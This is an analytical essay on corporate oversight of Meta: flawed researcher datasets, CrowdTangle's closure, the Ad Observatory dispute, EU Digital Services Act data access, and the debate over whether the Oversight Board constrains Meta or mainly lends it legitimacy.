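In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data it had given researchers accidentally omitted every US user without a detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) reports that the company apologized by email and on a call with 47 people. King said that dozens of papers had relied on the data, according to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. The data for other countries were unaffected.

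Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the flaw. Engadget reported that it came to light through a transparency report Facebook published that August. Giglietto had also signed the advisory committee's December 2019 statement, which warned that all findings depended on trusting platforms to supply complete and accurate data, and called for independent auditors to check it. There was no such auditor, and researchers had used the faulty data for a year and a half.

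The missing half of users differed systematically from the rest. In the corrected data, *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* found that people with no recorded political leaning viewed a great many links but seldom reacted to them. Researchers who studied only the remaining users would have mistaken the habits of politically engaged Americans for those of everyone.

In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their study of fake news on the corrected dataset. Fake news made up an estimated 7% of clicks in December 2018, compared with 10% in the original dataset. A representative panel run by Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, put the true share at only 2.5%. The researchers attributed the remaining gap to the rule that a link needed 100 public shares to be included, because fake stories that people see are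 more likely to be shared publicly than other links.

For this question, the error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is good reason to believe it was an accident. But Social Science One's safeguards would have been no better at catching an error in the company's favor. The commission could protect academics' freedom to publish, but neither the commission nor the academics had a second copy of the records to check Facebook's data against.

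### CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library

Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2016 and offered it free to newsrooms and later to academics. The tool counted likes, comments and shares on posts and scored how far a post was exceeding expectations. Garmur, King and colleagues give the example of a New York Times video posted 15 minutes earlier, whose interactions the tool compared with those of the newspaper's previous videos at the same age. A journalist could see that a rumour was starting to spread quickly, but not how many people had viewed it.

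The tool sometimes embarrassed Facebook, its owner. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, used it to publish daily lists of the links that got the most interactions on Facebook, and conservative commentators often dominated them. Facebook objected, fairly, that likes and comments are a poor guide to what most people see. In August 2021 the company began publishing reports on the most widely viewed posts. Giglietto used figures from the first report to expose the flaw in the Social Science One dataset.

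Meta stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in 2022. In April 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta, partly because it was withdrawing the tool without an adequate replacement before the European Parliament elections. Meta responded by providing public CrowdTangle dashboards for those elections, but it closed the tool on 14 August, twelve weeks before the US presidential election.

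The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, has better data in several respects. Researchers can search the full text of public posts on Facebook and Instagram, read comments and see view counts, which CrowdTangle did not show. Its main drawback is that applicants must belong to a university or another non-profit research institution. This excludes most commercial newsrooms, which had been CrowdTangle's main users.

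A data archive at the University of Michigan, rather than Meta, reviews researchers' applications, which makes it harder for the company to turn away a particular critic. Approved researchers do most of their analysis inside a secure online environment and can export only limited material. This protects people whose posts are in the library, particularly those who later delete them, but it also makes it harder to combine the posts with other data or to give a colleague a copy to check.

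### The Ad Observatory and its disabled accounts

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University, ran the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. Facebook's public library of political adverts did not show how advertisers had targeted each one, so in 2020 the researchers released Ad Observer, a browser extension for volunteers. When a volunteer used Facebook, the extension copied the adverts on the page and Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing them, then sent the copies to the researchers.

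In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop collecting data through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. In August 2021, it punished them for using this unpermitted method by disabling their personal accounts. They also lost access to the official advertising library and CrowdTangle, whose data they used in other work. The extension could still run in volunteers' browsers.

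Facebook cited privacy as its reason. Its rules prohibit automated collection, and it said the extension gathered information about people who had never installed it or agreed to take part. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, who had paid to show their material to the public. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and found that the extension did not collect information about users' friends. Facebook's concern was understandable, since it had recently let an academic's app harvest data for Cambridge Analytica, but the information this project collected was much less personal.

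Facebook also said it was acting in line with its FTC privacy settlement. Two days after Facebook disabled the accounts, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, wrote to Zuckerberg to reject that explanation. He said the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext. Facebook conceded that the settlement had not forced it to disable the accounts, but it did not restore them.

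The letter weakens the legal argument Facebook had used with Social Science One but does not refute it. Volunteers had chosen to install Ad Observer, whereas the users in the Social Science One dataset had never agreed to take part in a particular study. The episode shows that a company can exaggerate a legal restriction that suits its interests, and that outsiders may not know until the regulator contradicts it.

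### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

King and Persily suggested in 2020 that governments might have to compel companies to share data. The European Union did so in Article 40 of the DSA, which applies to platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

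The article creates two rights of access, one of which covers public information, such as posts anyone can read. Under European Commission (2025) guidance, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and take only what they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. Researchers apply directly to the platform, so the platform still handles the request first.

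The other right covers data that the public cannot see, and a regulator decides who gets it. The Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, a form of detailed EU legislation, in July 2025, and applications opened that October. The steps are as follows:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the national regulator at home or to the one in the country where the platform is based. For Meta, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland.
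2. The regulator where the platform is based checks the applicant and the project against the conditions in the law.
3. If it approves them, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days, but only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
5. The regulator decides whether to change the request, and the platform must then give access.

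This reverses an important part of the Social Science One arrangement, which required Facebook to agree to the topic in advance. A platform cannot reject a vetted project because it dislikes the question. Mondaq notes that the regulator can still end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions.

Getting approval has been slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) recounts one team's attempt to get data from TikTok. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. It wanted, among other things, fuller evidence of the team's independence from commercial interests and of its security arrangements.

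These applicants were unusually well prepared, since two of them had taken part in a pilot to work out how Article 40 should operate. They still failed on five counts, so a scholar without legal help would probably struggle. But most of the faults they describe are gaps in an application, which a team can fill before reapplying, whereas the academics waiting for Facebook's data in 2019 had no equivalent remedy.

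Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, but none had yet obtained any data, according to a European Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said the process was improving. On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to prepare for the first requests, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). In September, in his notes on a conference in Hamburg, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) still described Article 40 as helpful but "not a perfect solution".

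The right to public data has been in force longer, and the Commission has begun to enforce it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Researcher access was one of three grounds, along with X's paid verification badges and its advertising library. The Commission objected that X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data independently, including by scraping (copying it automatically from web pages). EU law can therefore protect some data collection that platforms' rules prohibit.

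Meta and TikTok have received only preliminary findings on researchers' access to data, which are formal accusations that they can answer before the European Commission decides. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Commission said both companies might be putting researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law, according to PYMNTS. TikTok later settled a separate complaint about advertising, while the investigation into its treatment of researchers continued.

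On 30 November 2026 Meta settled the other charges the European Commission brought against it in October 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the company has four months to make it easier for users to report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions. The announcement contains no commitment on researcher access, so the charge on that issue apparently remains open.

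## The case that these bodies constrain companies

Most people who argue that the Oversight Board constrains Meta either sit on the Board or work for Meta. They include two Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, and the co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, in their essay on independent oversight. They have seen firsthand how Meta responds to the Board, but they are also defending their own work.

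Two outsiders support the Board with more reservations. Kate Klonick gave it a "reluctant C" in an interview for Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* in December 2025, though she still thought the project worth doing. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) criticises the Board for avoiding the hardest questions about online speech, but she concedes that Meta has not captured it and that it has won some reforms campaigners had sought for years without success. Her concession is stronger evidence than the members' praise because it goes against her own argument.

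### The price of breaking a promise

The argument begins with Zuckerberg's public commitment in 2019, reported by AFP, that the Board's decisions would bind the company even if he disagreed with them. Meta would therefore find it harder to ignore the Board than an ordinary critic, because journalists could report that its chief executive had broken his word.

Suzanne Nossel, another Board member, alludes to this kind of self-binding in the title of *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Meta is less tightly bound than Odysseus was, because it could release itself at any time.

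Some invented figures show which rulings such a promise can affect. Suppose that ignoring an ordinary critic costs Meta $1 million in bad publicity, and that defying the Board would cost $10 million. If a ruling costs $100,000 to obey, Meta's obedience proves little, because it would have given in to an ordinary critic too. If the ruling costs $5 million, Meta obeys only because of the promise. If it costs $50 million, Meta disobeys and accepts the bad publicity. In this example, the Board constrains Meta only when a ruling costs between $1 million and $10 million to obey.

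Yoshino's example of a ruling against Meta's interests is the Board's 2023 order to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents. Meta removed the video, though Yoshino recalled on the podcast with Klonick, Frazier and colleagues that he had feared Hun Sen would expel Facebook from the country.

Advisory councils without such a promise are easier to discard. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) recall that Elon Musk announced a new content moderation body when he bought Twitter, then dissolved the company's existing council two months later. They credit Meta as the only social media company to accept meaningful outside oversight.

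### Answers and published reasons

The Board can also make Meta explain itself, because the company must give it case files and public replies. Yoshino described the Board's view into the company as a "keyhole", but said it was far more than anyone else outside Meta had. That claim leaves out regulators, since Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement already provided for an outside assessor who could run tests. It is more accurate for decisions about speech, especially outside Europe.

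One example is cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. After a whistleblower revealed the programme, the Board questioned Meta about how it worked. According to the Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. In another inquiry, Meta disclosed that the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", led to more removals than any other word.

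Meta probably would not have told the public these things without its duty to answer. But the company can still withhold important information. A leak first exposed cross-check, and Douek notes that the Board once publicly reprimanded Meta for giving it misleading answers. Meta also declined to publish the data it uses to judge how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement.

The Board publishes its reasons, so other people can use them. A campaigner whose post is removed can quote what the Board decided about a similar one. An employee who wants to change a rule can cite the opinion to colleagues instead of relying on her own judgement. Yoshino and Lemos add that publication lets the public criticise the Board's reasoning too. Facebook could instead have chosen a body that reviewed its rules in private, as Douek points out, and many platforms have such advisory groups.

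Staff at other platforms also read the opinions. Yoshino said some had told him that they "totally free ride" on the Board's work and so had no reason to sign up for it. This is good evidence that the Board's reasoning is useful, but it also helps explain why no second company has joined to share the cost.

Klonick sees a further benefit for campaign groups. She told Platformer that getting a platform's attention used to be "black magic" that depended on knowing someone at the company. Groups can now send evidence to the Board, which had received more than 11,000 public comments by the time of its five-year report. Klonick said many once-sceptical groups told her around then that they loved it.

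### Why recommendations matter more than rulings

While interviewing for a seat on the Board, Yoshino kept asking whether its decisions were binding, because he did not want to be a "heat shield" for Meta. He now thinks the Board's recommendations have had more impact than its rulings. Like Klonick, he thinks many of the rulings merely correct obvious mistakes. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, went further, telling Platformer it was "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts mean very much in themselves. He thinks a case is useful mainly as a way to examine a wider problem.

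In a case from Colombia, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to one of Meta's banks of forbidden images, and software then automatically removed copies, whoever posted them. The Oversight Board could order Meta to restore the post under appeal, but other users would have kept losing theirs. It therefore recommended that Meta quickly take an image out of the bank if users often succeed in appealing its removal from the platform. According to the Board, Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and introduced a way to detect sudden spikes in wrongful matches.

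The Board had to insist on this broader role. In one of its first cases, Facebook argued that the Board should drop an appeal over a breast cancer post because the company had already restored the post. The Board refused, which allowed it to keep asking questions and make recommendations. Facebook said in 2021 that the recommendations went further than it had expected and that several would take months or years of investment. Douek treats both episodes as signs of real independence. They are among the best evidence that the Board constrains the company, because the Board took on work its funder had not planned to give it.

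Still, Yoshino's concession complicates that view, because Meta may decline the recommendations, which matter more than the rulings it must obey. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part, but the rest could be the ones hardest for Meta to adopt. Yoshino described the Board's influence as "soft power". If he is right, the Board mostly persuades Meta, and whether it also constrains Meta depends on how often it gets changes the company did not want.

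### What executives came to think

While Klonick was studying the Board's creation, she heard that senior Meta executives were trying to kill the project. By August 2026, she reported that people among the company's top 50, who told her they had opposed the Board throughout that period, had come to value it. She explained that the Board gathers views and legal standards from around the world in a way Meta could hardly manage alone. She also said the policy team loves the Board because its members do so much "incredibly hard thinking" for them.

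The executives' later respect for the Board partly supports the argument that it constrains Meta. They had presumably fought the Board because they expected it to cause trouble, so they had no obvious reason to flatter it. Their respect could also give its recommendations more force, since Meta's managers decide which ones to adopt.

The other explanation is that the executives stopped fearing the Board once they found that it caused them little trouble. A company might be just as grateful to a good consultant for hard thinking. People can come to respect a body that restrains them, but they rarely thank it mainly for saving them work.

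Klonick did not name the executives who changed their minds. This matters because approval from policy staff is weak evidence that the Board can restrain the people in charge of advertising or government relations. Platformer reported that during 2025 Meta sidelined its policy team and let lobbyists rewrite its rules to please the Trump administration. If so, some of the Board's strongest supporters at Meta lost influence when it most needed allies. Klonick's account is therefore good evidence that Meta finds the Board useful, but if anything it slightly weakens the case that the Board constrains the company.

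Meta's public praise has the same weakness. In March 2026, Meta called the Board an "industry-leading model" that helps it with some of its most complex decisions. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* credited outside accountability with driving "meaningful innovation in platform governance". Neither description suggests that the Board stops Meta from doing what it wants. The co-chairs' remark that Meta has not always liked their criticism is better evidence of constraint than this praise.

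### The alternatives to private oversight

Yoshino said the right question about the Board is "compared to what?" One alternative is legislation, which Yoshino and Lemos consider necessary but too slow to keep up with technology. The Board is not quick either, since an ordinary appeal can take six months. But it can apply existing principles to a new kind of post without waiting for a new law, and it can revise its advice in the next case.

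Another risk is that a government with power over what platforms publish may use it against its critics. "It's bad for government to control speech," Klonick told Platformer. "And it's bad for billionaires to control speech." *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by a founding member of the Board, gives a recent example from Gabon, where the authorities suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying among their reasons. The Board member wants a "third way" between companies and states, and thinks oversight paid for by a company is better than none. In the United States, the First Amendment generally prevents Congress from ordering a platform to delete a cruel but lawful post, but the Board can order Meta to do so.

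The danger of censorship is a strong argument against letting officials decide which lawful posts stay up, but a much weaker one against laws about procedure. As Carozza and Nossel acknowledge, European rules already require platforms to disclose what they remove and why, and to explain how their algorithms recommend posts. A government can demand this information without choosing which opinions people may express. The danger of censorship is therefore a reason to have an independent body for disputes about speech, but not to leave disclosure to voluntary promises.

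Yoshino agrees that private oversight should not replace regulation, and says he has seen no evidence that the Board has delayed any. His argument depends on this second point, because even modest improvements count in the Board's favour if it is not holding back better laws. If it is, the improvements have to be weighed against that loss.

### The parallel case for data partnerships

The case for data-sharing partnerships also rests on a comparison with the alternative. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Facebook's ranking algorithm makes people more hostile to their political opponents. Observing that hostile users see angrier posts is not enough, because those users may have sought the posts out. The researcher needs to change the feeds of some randomly chosen users, leave the others alone, and compare the two groups later.

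Only the company can experiment with what users see across its own apps. A browser extension can rearrange what volunteers see on their computers, but the volunteers may not be typical users, and many will also use Facebook on their phones. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access to data but no express right to make a platform run a new experiment. Data alone could not show what caused the shifts in news engagement around Facebook's two algorithm updates.

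A research partnership can also bind a company, much as the Board's charter does. Before anyone knew what Social Science One's researchers would find, Facebook promised them the freedom to publish, so trying to suppress an unwelcome result would have meant openly breaking that promise.

Imperfect access to data is usually better than none, but it can be worse when researchers don't know what is wrong with the data. Facebook's link data left out half of its American users, and on some questions, scholars who did not know this would have been better off with no data than with figures they wrongly trusted. An experiment run by the company carries a similar risk, because outsiders may be unable to check that it changed the feeds as agreed.

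### What this view predicts

If these bodies constrain companies, Meta should sometimes comply when doing so is against its interests. Such compliance is stronger evidence when the company's reputation is not already in crisis. Klonick told Platformer that in 2020 technology companies felt more vulnerable to American regulators, partly because "they couldn't buy the White House". Compliance since 2025 is therefore stronger evidence than compliance in 2021. If Meta followed rulings that were easy to accept but regularly declined recommendations that went against its interests, that would be evidence against the view that these bodies constrain it.

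The Board should also keep its money, remit and access to information after it criticises Meta. In September 2026 it called the company's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, 2026). In October it criticised Meta for wrongly acting against political accounts in the United States and Brazil (IANS, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, 2026).

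Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had committed enough money to run the Board through 2028 and would keep referring cases and answering questions. If the Board constrains Meta, we would expect Meta to keep those commitments while the Board stays as critical as before. The Board's survival alone would be weak evidence, because a board that softened its criticism to keep its funding would survive too.

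If research partnerships constrain a company, we would expect academics to publish findings that harm it and the company to keep working with them afterwards. A favourable finding does not by itself show bias, since the platform may be innocent of that particular charge. It would be more worrying if damaging results came out late, if the company had kept the most dangerous questions off the agenda, or if it ended a partnership soon after an embarrassing paper.

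## The case that they mainly lend legitimacy

Critics who think the Oversight Board mainly benefits Meta disagree about how. Campaigners call the Board a shield, saying Meta gave it little power and uses it to draw attention away from the business that does the harm. Evelyn Douek thinks the Board is independent and has improved Meta, but that it wins approval by following proper procedure while leaving the hardest questions unanswered. A much wider remit would satisfy many of the campaigners but not Douek, who thinks a public regulator could fail in the same way.

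### The Board as a shield

Critics objected to the Board before it had heard a case. In May 2020, days after Facebook named the first members, the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan called the project a "folly". Hertie School's *Metaphors matter* (2021) summarises his argument that a self-regulatory body that oversees only one company and gives non-binding advice is unlikely to have much effect. Two months later, a coalition of civil rights, press freedom and environmental groups asked the Board's American members to resign unless they got the power to act quickly on voter suppression and climate denial, according to Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020).

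That September the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr founded a rival, the Real Facebook Oversight Board. Its 25 original members included the president of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, and Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. It was a campaign group with no authority over Facebook, but it could comment on anything the company did, whereas the official Board had to keep to its remit.

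The early Facebook investor Roger McNamee and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, both founding members of a critics' group called the Real Facebook Oversight Board, argued in Time in January 2021 that Meta's Oversight Board was an effort "to cloak harmful decisions in a veil of legitimacy". They said it could hear only a handful of cases, always late, while millions of harmful posts appeared every day. It also judged individual posts, while they thought the main problem was a business that profits from harmful material because people engage with it. They wanted governments to restrict the use of personal data, break up the largest technology companies and make executives personally liable for harm.

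McNamee and Ressa also expected the Board to recommend reinstating Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended that month, because they thought Facebook wanted him back. The Board upheld the suspension and told Facebook to decide how long it should last. That counts against the cruder version of the shield argument, in which the Board just gives Facebook the rulings it wants.

In April 2021 Jessica González and Carmen Scurato of Free Press, which had warned of a "veneer of legitimacy" in 2019, called on every Board member to resign. Douek quotes them calling the Board "dysfunctional by design". Their demand makes sense if Facebook is using the members' reputations, since members can withdraw those by leaving, but less sense if the members are winning changes that nobody else could.

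### Remit, language and attention

A company that wants to use an oversight body as a shield has to decide what the body may examine. Meta kept advertising and ranking out of the Board's remit and, as Douek notes, the Board could not at first consider posts that Facebook had left up. If a false rumour about a minority reaches two million people, the Board can now recommend wider changes and order Meta to delete the post, but it cannot rule on the ranking system that spread the rumour or the advertising Meta sold beside it.

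Douek compares this arrangement with courts under authoritarian governments. A ruler may allow judges real independence but keep them away from the matters the regime cares about most. The regime then looks lawful without risking rulings against its main interests. If Meta's reasoning is similar, evidence that the Board's members vote freely does not refute the shield argument. Free votes on posts pose little risk to Meta if its profits depend on other things.

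Meta also decides how widely each ruling applies. Wong and Floridi (2022), in *Meta’s Oversight Board*, count this among the Board's main weaknesses, along with its narrow jurisdiction, limited impact and lack of diversity. When they wrote, Meta could extend a ruling to remove matching posts but not to restore ones it had recently taken down. A user could therefore win an appeal without helping others whose matching posts Meta had already removed.

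Defenders reply that a narrow remit can grow. In April 2021 Facebook let users appeal about posts it had left up. Wong and Floridi, drawing on Douek's earlier work, add that Meta is more likely to widen the Board's jurisdiction if the Board's policy advice is not binding. *The Oversight Board’s Dormant Power to Review Facebook’s Algorithms* argues that the Board has an unused power over those algorithms. The remit has grown, most recently towards appeals about accounts. But neither addition covers advertising or ranking, so the reply has not yet answered the campaigners' main complaint.

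Courtroom language also helps shield Meta. In a memo that Douek quotes, Noah Feldman argued for a public, judicial design to "capture the legitimacy benefits of decisional independence". Cowls, Darius and colleagues (2024), in *Constitutional metaphors*, traced how journalists came to call the Board Facebook's "supreme court". They argue that the label obscures the Board's purpose and gives a company's creation the political standing of a real court.

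Scholars helped to spread the comparison between the Board and a court. An article from the Hertie School criticises leading experts for saying the Board is not a court and then spending pages analysing it as one. It recommends calling the Board corporate self-regulation, which would lead people to ask when self-regulation works and what laws they need. The comparison has since spread widely. Douek reports that the main legal databases carry the Board's decisions, and that Israel's Supreme Court has cited the Board as an example of the due process Meta offers.

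The court model does oblige the Board to publish its reasons. Some scholars prefer to compare the Board to an international human rights tribunal, which also has no police to enforce its judgments. But a tribunal applies treaties that states have agreed to, whereas the Board mostly applies rules written by the company it is judging. Even so, Douek points to a case in which the Board overturned a decision because Meta's own rule violated human rights standards, which a court that existed purely for show would have had no reason to do.

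Facebook started to benefit from the Board's reputation well before the Board could constrain it. In March 2019, a year and a half before the Board accepted a case, Zuckerberg cited the planned body as an example for lawmakers considering regulation. Accountable Tech's *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020) records that Facebook missed its target of naming the first members by the end of 2019. In the meantime, Facebook could cite the Board as independent oversight, although it had no members and had issued no rulings. This is some of the best evidence for the shield argument, but one would also expect a company building something new to recruit slowly.

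The Board's rulings attracted heavy coverage. On the day of the Trump ruling, The Daily Beast's *Facebook’s Toothless, Authoritarian ‘Oversight Board’ Is Downright Trumpy* called the Board "corporate consultancy rebranded" and said it had no means of understanding the financial motives behind Facebook's decisions. A former Facebook insider who had worked on election advertising was milder in The Daily Beast's *Believe Me, Mark Zuckerberg Isn’t Going to Police Himself*, agreeing with several of the Board's recommendations but pointing out that critics had been making them for years.

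That last remark supports the defenders as much as the critics, because if Meta ignored an idea for years and adopted it when the Board asked, the Board had influence that the critics lacked. Douek gives two examples. At the Board's prompting, Meta commissioned an outside review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine, which found unintentional bias that harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Meta also agreed to tell users when it removes a post because of a government request that isn't backed by a legal order.

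Columbia Journalism Review quoted Michael McConnell, then a co-chair, as saying the Board's job was to bring "some discipline" to a company with too much power. Chander (2019), in *A Facebook Supreme Court?*, had defended the idea by adapting Churchill's remark about democracy, calling it the worst idea "except for all the others". Both defences are reasonable for disputes over speech, but they are little use to someone whose complaint is about data collection or monopoly.

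### Douek's criticism

Douek studied the Board's work up to the end of June 2023. She complains that it neglected what it was best qualified to do. Its members are mostly experts on law, rights and public life, not engineers, so one would expect them to be good at explaining what a private company owes the people who speak on its platforms.

The Board usually applies a test from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that limits how governments restrict speech. A restriction must rest on clear public rules, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. But Meta, unlike a government, cannot imprison anyone. It also has commercial interests and has tools that governments lack, such as placing a warning over a photograph or showing a post to fewer people. Someone therefore has to work out how the test should change when a company restricts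 speech.

In one of its first decisions, the Board called this its "principal task", but Douek finds that the Board never seriously attempted it. In later opinions, the Board justifies the test largely by noting that it has always used that test. In a Dutch case, the Board let Meta ban images of Zwarte Piet, a traditional character played in blackface, while accepting that a state could not impose a general ban on blackface. It did not explain which difference between Meta and a state justified treating them differently.

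Three decisions about warning screens, which cover a picture until the user clicks through, show why thin reasons matter:

- **Sudan, June 2022.** Meta had restored a graphic video of a wounded person and put a warning screen over it. The Board approved. It said the screen was no great burden on viewers and protected the dignity of the person shown.
- **Ukraine, November 2022.** A post comparing the Russian army to Nazis included a photograph of what appeared to be a dead body lying face down in a street. The Board ruled that a warning screen was unnecessary because the photograph showed no clear signs of violence. It listed the Sudan decision among its sources but did not discuss it.
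- **Armenian prisoners, June 2023.** The Board approved a warning screen on a video showing prisoners of war and casualties. It relied on the Sudan decision, acknowledged the tension with the Ukraine one, and said little more than that the Ukraine photograph was less graphic.

A moderator deciding whether to put a warning on a photograph of a covered body after an air strike would seem to get conflicting guidance from the Board. The Sudan decision seems to favour a warning, because clicking through is a small burden on viewers and the dead person has dignity to protect, but the Ukraine decision seems to oppose one because no wound is visible. If gore matters more than dignity, the Board should have said so and explained why. If it gives priority to dignity, the person lying in the Ukrainian street also had a claim to it.

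Douek accepts that the three results may be compatible but objects that the Board left others to guess how. Different panels may have decided the cases, which would explain some of the inconsistency, but the Board does not sign its opinions, so no member's reputation suffers for a poor one. The small number of cases also hides the problem. The Board issued 45 decisions in its first three years, so it rarely had to reconcile one ruling with another.

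The Board has also handed difficult questions back to Meta. In July 2022 Meta asked whether it should keep removing false claims about COVID-19. Nine months later the Board advised it to keep the policy for the time being and begin reassessing each of the 80 claims it was removing, a job Meta had more or less asked the Board to do. In a case about nudity and gender identity, the Board told Meta to define clear criteria that respected human rights but did not propose any. Douek interprets the Trump ruling as another example.

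### Counting what is easy to count

The Board tracks whether Meta carries out its recommendations. Douek thinks the Board should also ask whether anyone is better off. If the Board recommends that Meta tell users which hate speech rule they broke, and Meta does, the Board can record a success that day. It would take more work to find out whether those users understood the message, whether they stopped breaking the rule, or whether anyone else on the platform encountered less abuse.

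Meta's own labels can make the count of implemented recommendations look even better. When the Board asked it to increase its investment in digital literacy, Meta said it would continue rolling out existing programmes and classed the recommendation as fully implemented.

The overturn rate has a similar flaw. Wong and Floridi treat the Board's willingness to overrule Meta as one of its strengths, and count 20 reversals in 27 decisions by September 2022. But Douek points out that Meta often concedes its mistake as soon as the Board considers a case, and the Board still announces that it has overturned the original decision. In 2022 Meta admitted error in 32 of the 50 cases on the Board's shortlist. The Board deserves credit for finding those errors, but Meta did not dispute them.

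The number of appeals to the Board is also small relative to the scale of Meta's moderation. The Board received about 3,537 appeals a day in 2022 and presented the figure as a sign of public demand. In the last quarter of that year, Meta acted on roughly 35.6 million pieces of content and received about 140,600 internal appeals each day. By those figures, the Board received about one appeal for every 10,000 pieces of content Meta acted on, and one for every 40 internal appeals.

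The Board has a fair defence here. Researchers have argued for decades about what hate speech laws do, so nobody should expect a small organisation to measure the social effect of a clearer notification. People also disagree about which effects are good, since some want Meta to remove less and others want it to remove more. And a person whose post Meta removes may deserve a reason whether or not it changes her behaviour. Douek grants that measurement is hard but thinks the Board could at least say what it is trying to achieve. In 2023 the Board began publishing some data on its impact, which showed that its advice had led Meta to send more posts to human reviewers. Douek replies that this still only describes procedure, because nobody had shown that the extra review produced better decisions.

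### Why caution pays

Douek attributes these habits to the Board's position between Meta and the public. Meta wants the Board to make the company's decisions look legitimate, and will keep obeying it only while that benefit outweighs the drawbacks. The Board therefore has to look tough enough that defying it would embarrass Meta. But if it demands too much, Meta may refuse, which would make the Board look weak and the next refusal less embarrassing.

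The Board's safest course is to criticise Meta's procedures. This earns headlines about a rebuke, does Meta little harm and avoids angering either side of a political argument. One Board member described the early fear that "if we play too hardball, they may shut us out entirely".

The Board may therefore need to be cautious to survive. New courts often postpone contentious questions until they have enough support to withstand the reaction, and a confrontation that ended the Board in its first year would have helped no one. Douek accepts that the strategy was rational and that nobody can know whether a bolder Board would have lasted, but she thinks this excuse gets weaker as the Board gets older. If the Board keeps sending hard questions back to Meta, the company will have less reason to ask them, and the Board members' expertise will be wasted.

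More fundamentally, she argues that journalists, academics and campaigners mostly rewarded the Board for holding consultations, citing human rights law and scolding Meta, when they could have punished it for weak reasoning or for failing to show results. "Better than nothing" is a low standard, though they had good reason to welcome any improvement on Zuckerberg's unchecked power. People who cannot agree on what content moderation should achieve can still agree that it should look fair, so an institution that depends on their approval will put its effort into looking fair.

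This part of the argument is harder to prove than her criticism of the opinions. Attention from elites is not the same as approval from the public, and the Board might have written short, cautious opinions because twenty busy people had to agree on them. Still, some of the complaints have lasted. Chu (*The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight*, 2026) credits the Board with more transparency and with influencing Meta's policies, but faults its narrow jurisdiction and selective use of human rights law. She also considers its independence limited, which is closer to the campaigners' view than to Douek's.

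### What the critics predict

If the Board mainly shields Meta from criticism, Meta should comply when doing so is easy. The campaigners would expect few rulings to be burdensome enough to test Meta's promise to obey, because the company excluded the subjects where obeying would hurt it most. Near-perfect compliance on individual posts would fit their view as well as the defenders', so the recommendations Meta declines are more informative.

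If the shield argument is right, Meta's core business should also be unaffected. Even one adopted recommendation that clearly reduced advertising revenue or the time people spend on Meta's apps would be strong evidence against the argument, whereas a long list of clearer rules and better notifications would not.

Finally, if the Board mainly lends legitimacy, Meta can be expected to withdraw once it no longer needs the Board for its reputation. In January 2025 Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without the Board's input. McConnell publicly doubted that the new approach to fact-checking would work and said Meta gave the impression of yielding to American political pressure, according to Fortune (2025). Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition with more than 250 members had asked the whole Board to resign.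 Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025) quoted a spokesman for the Real Facebook Oversight Board as saying that "the experiment has failed".
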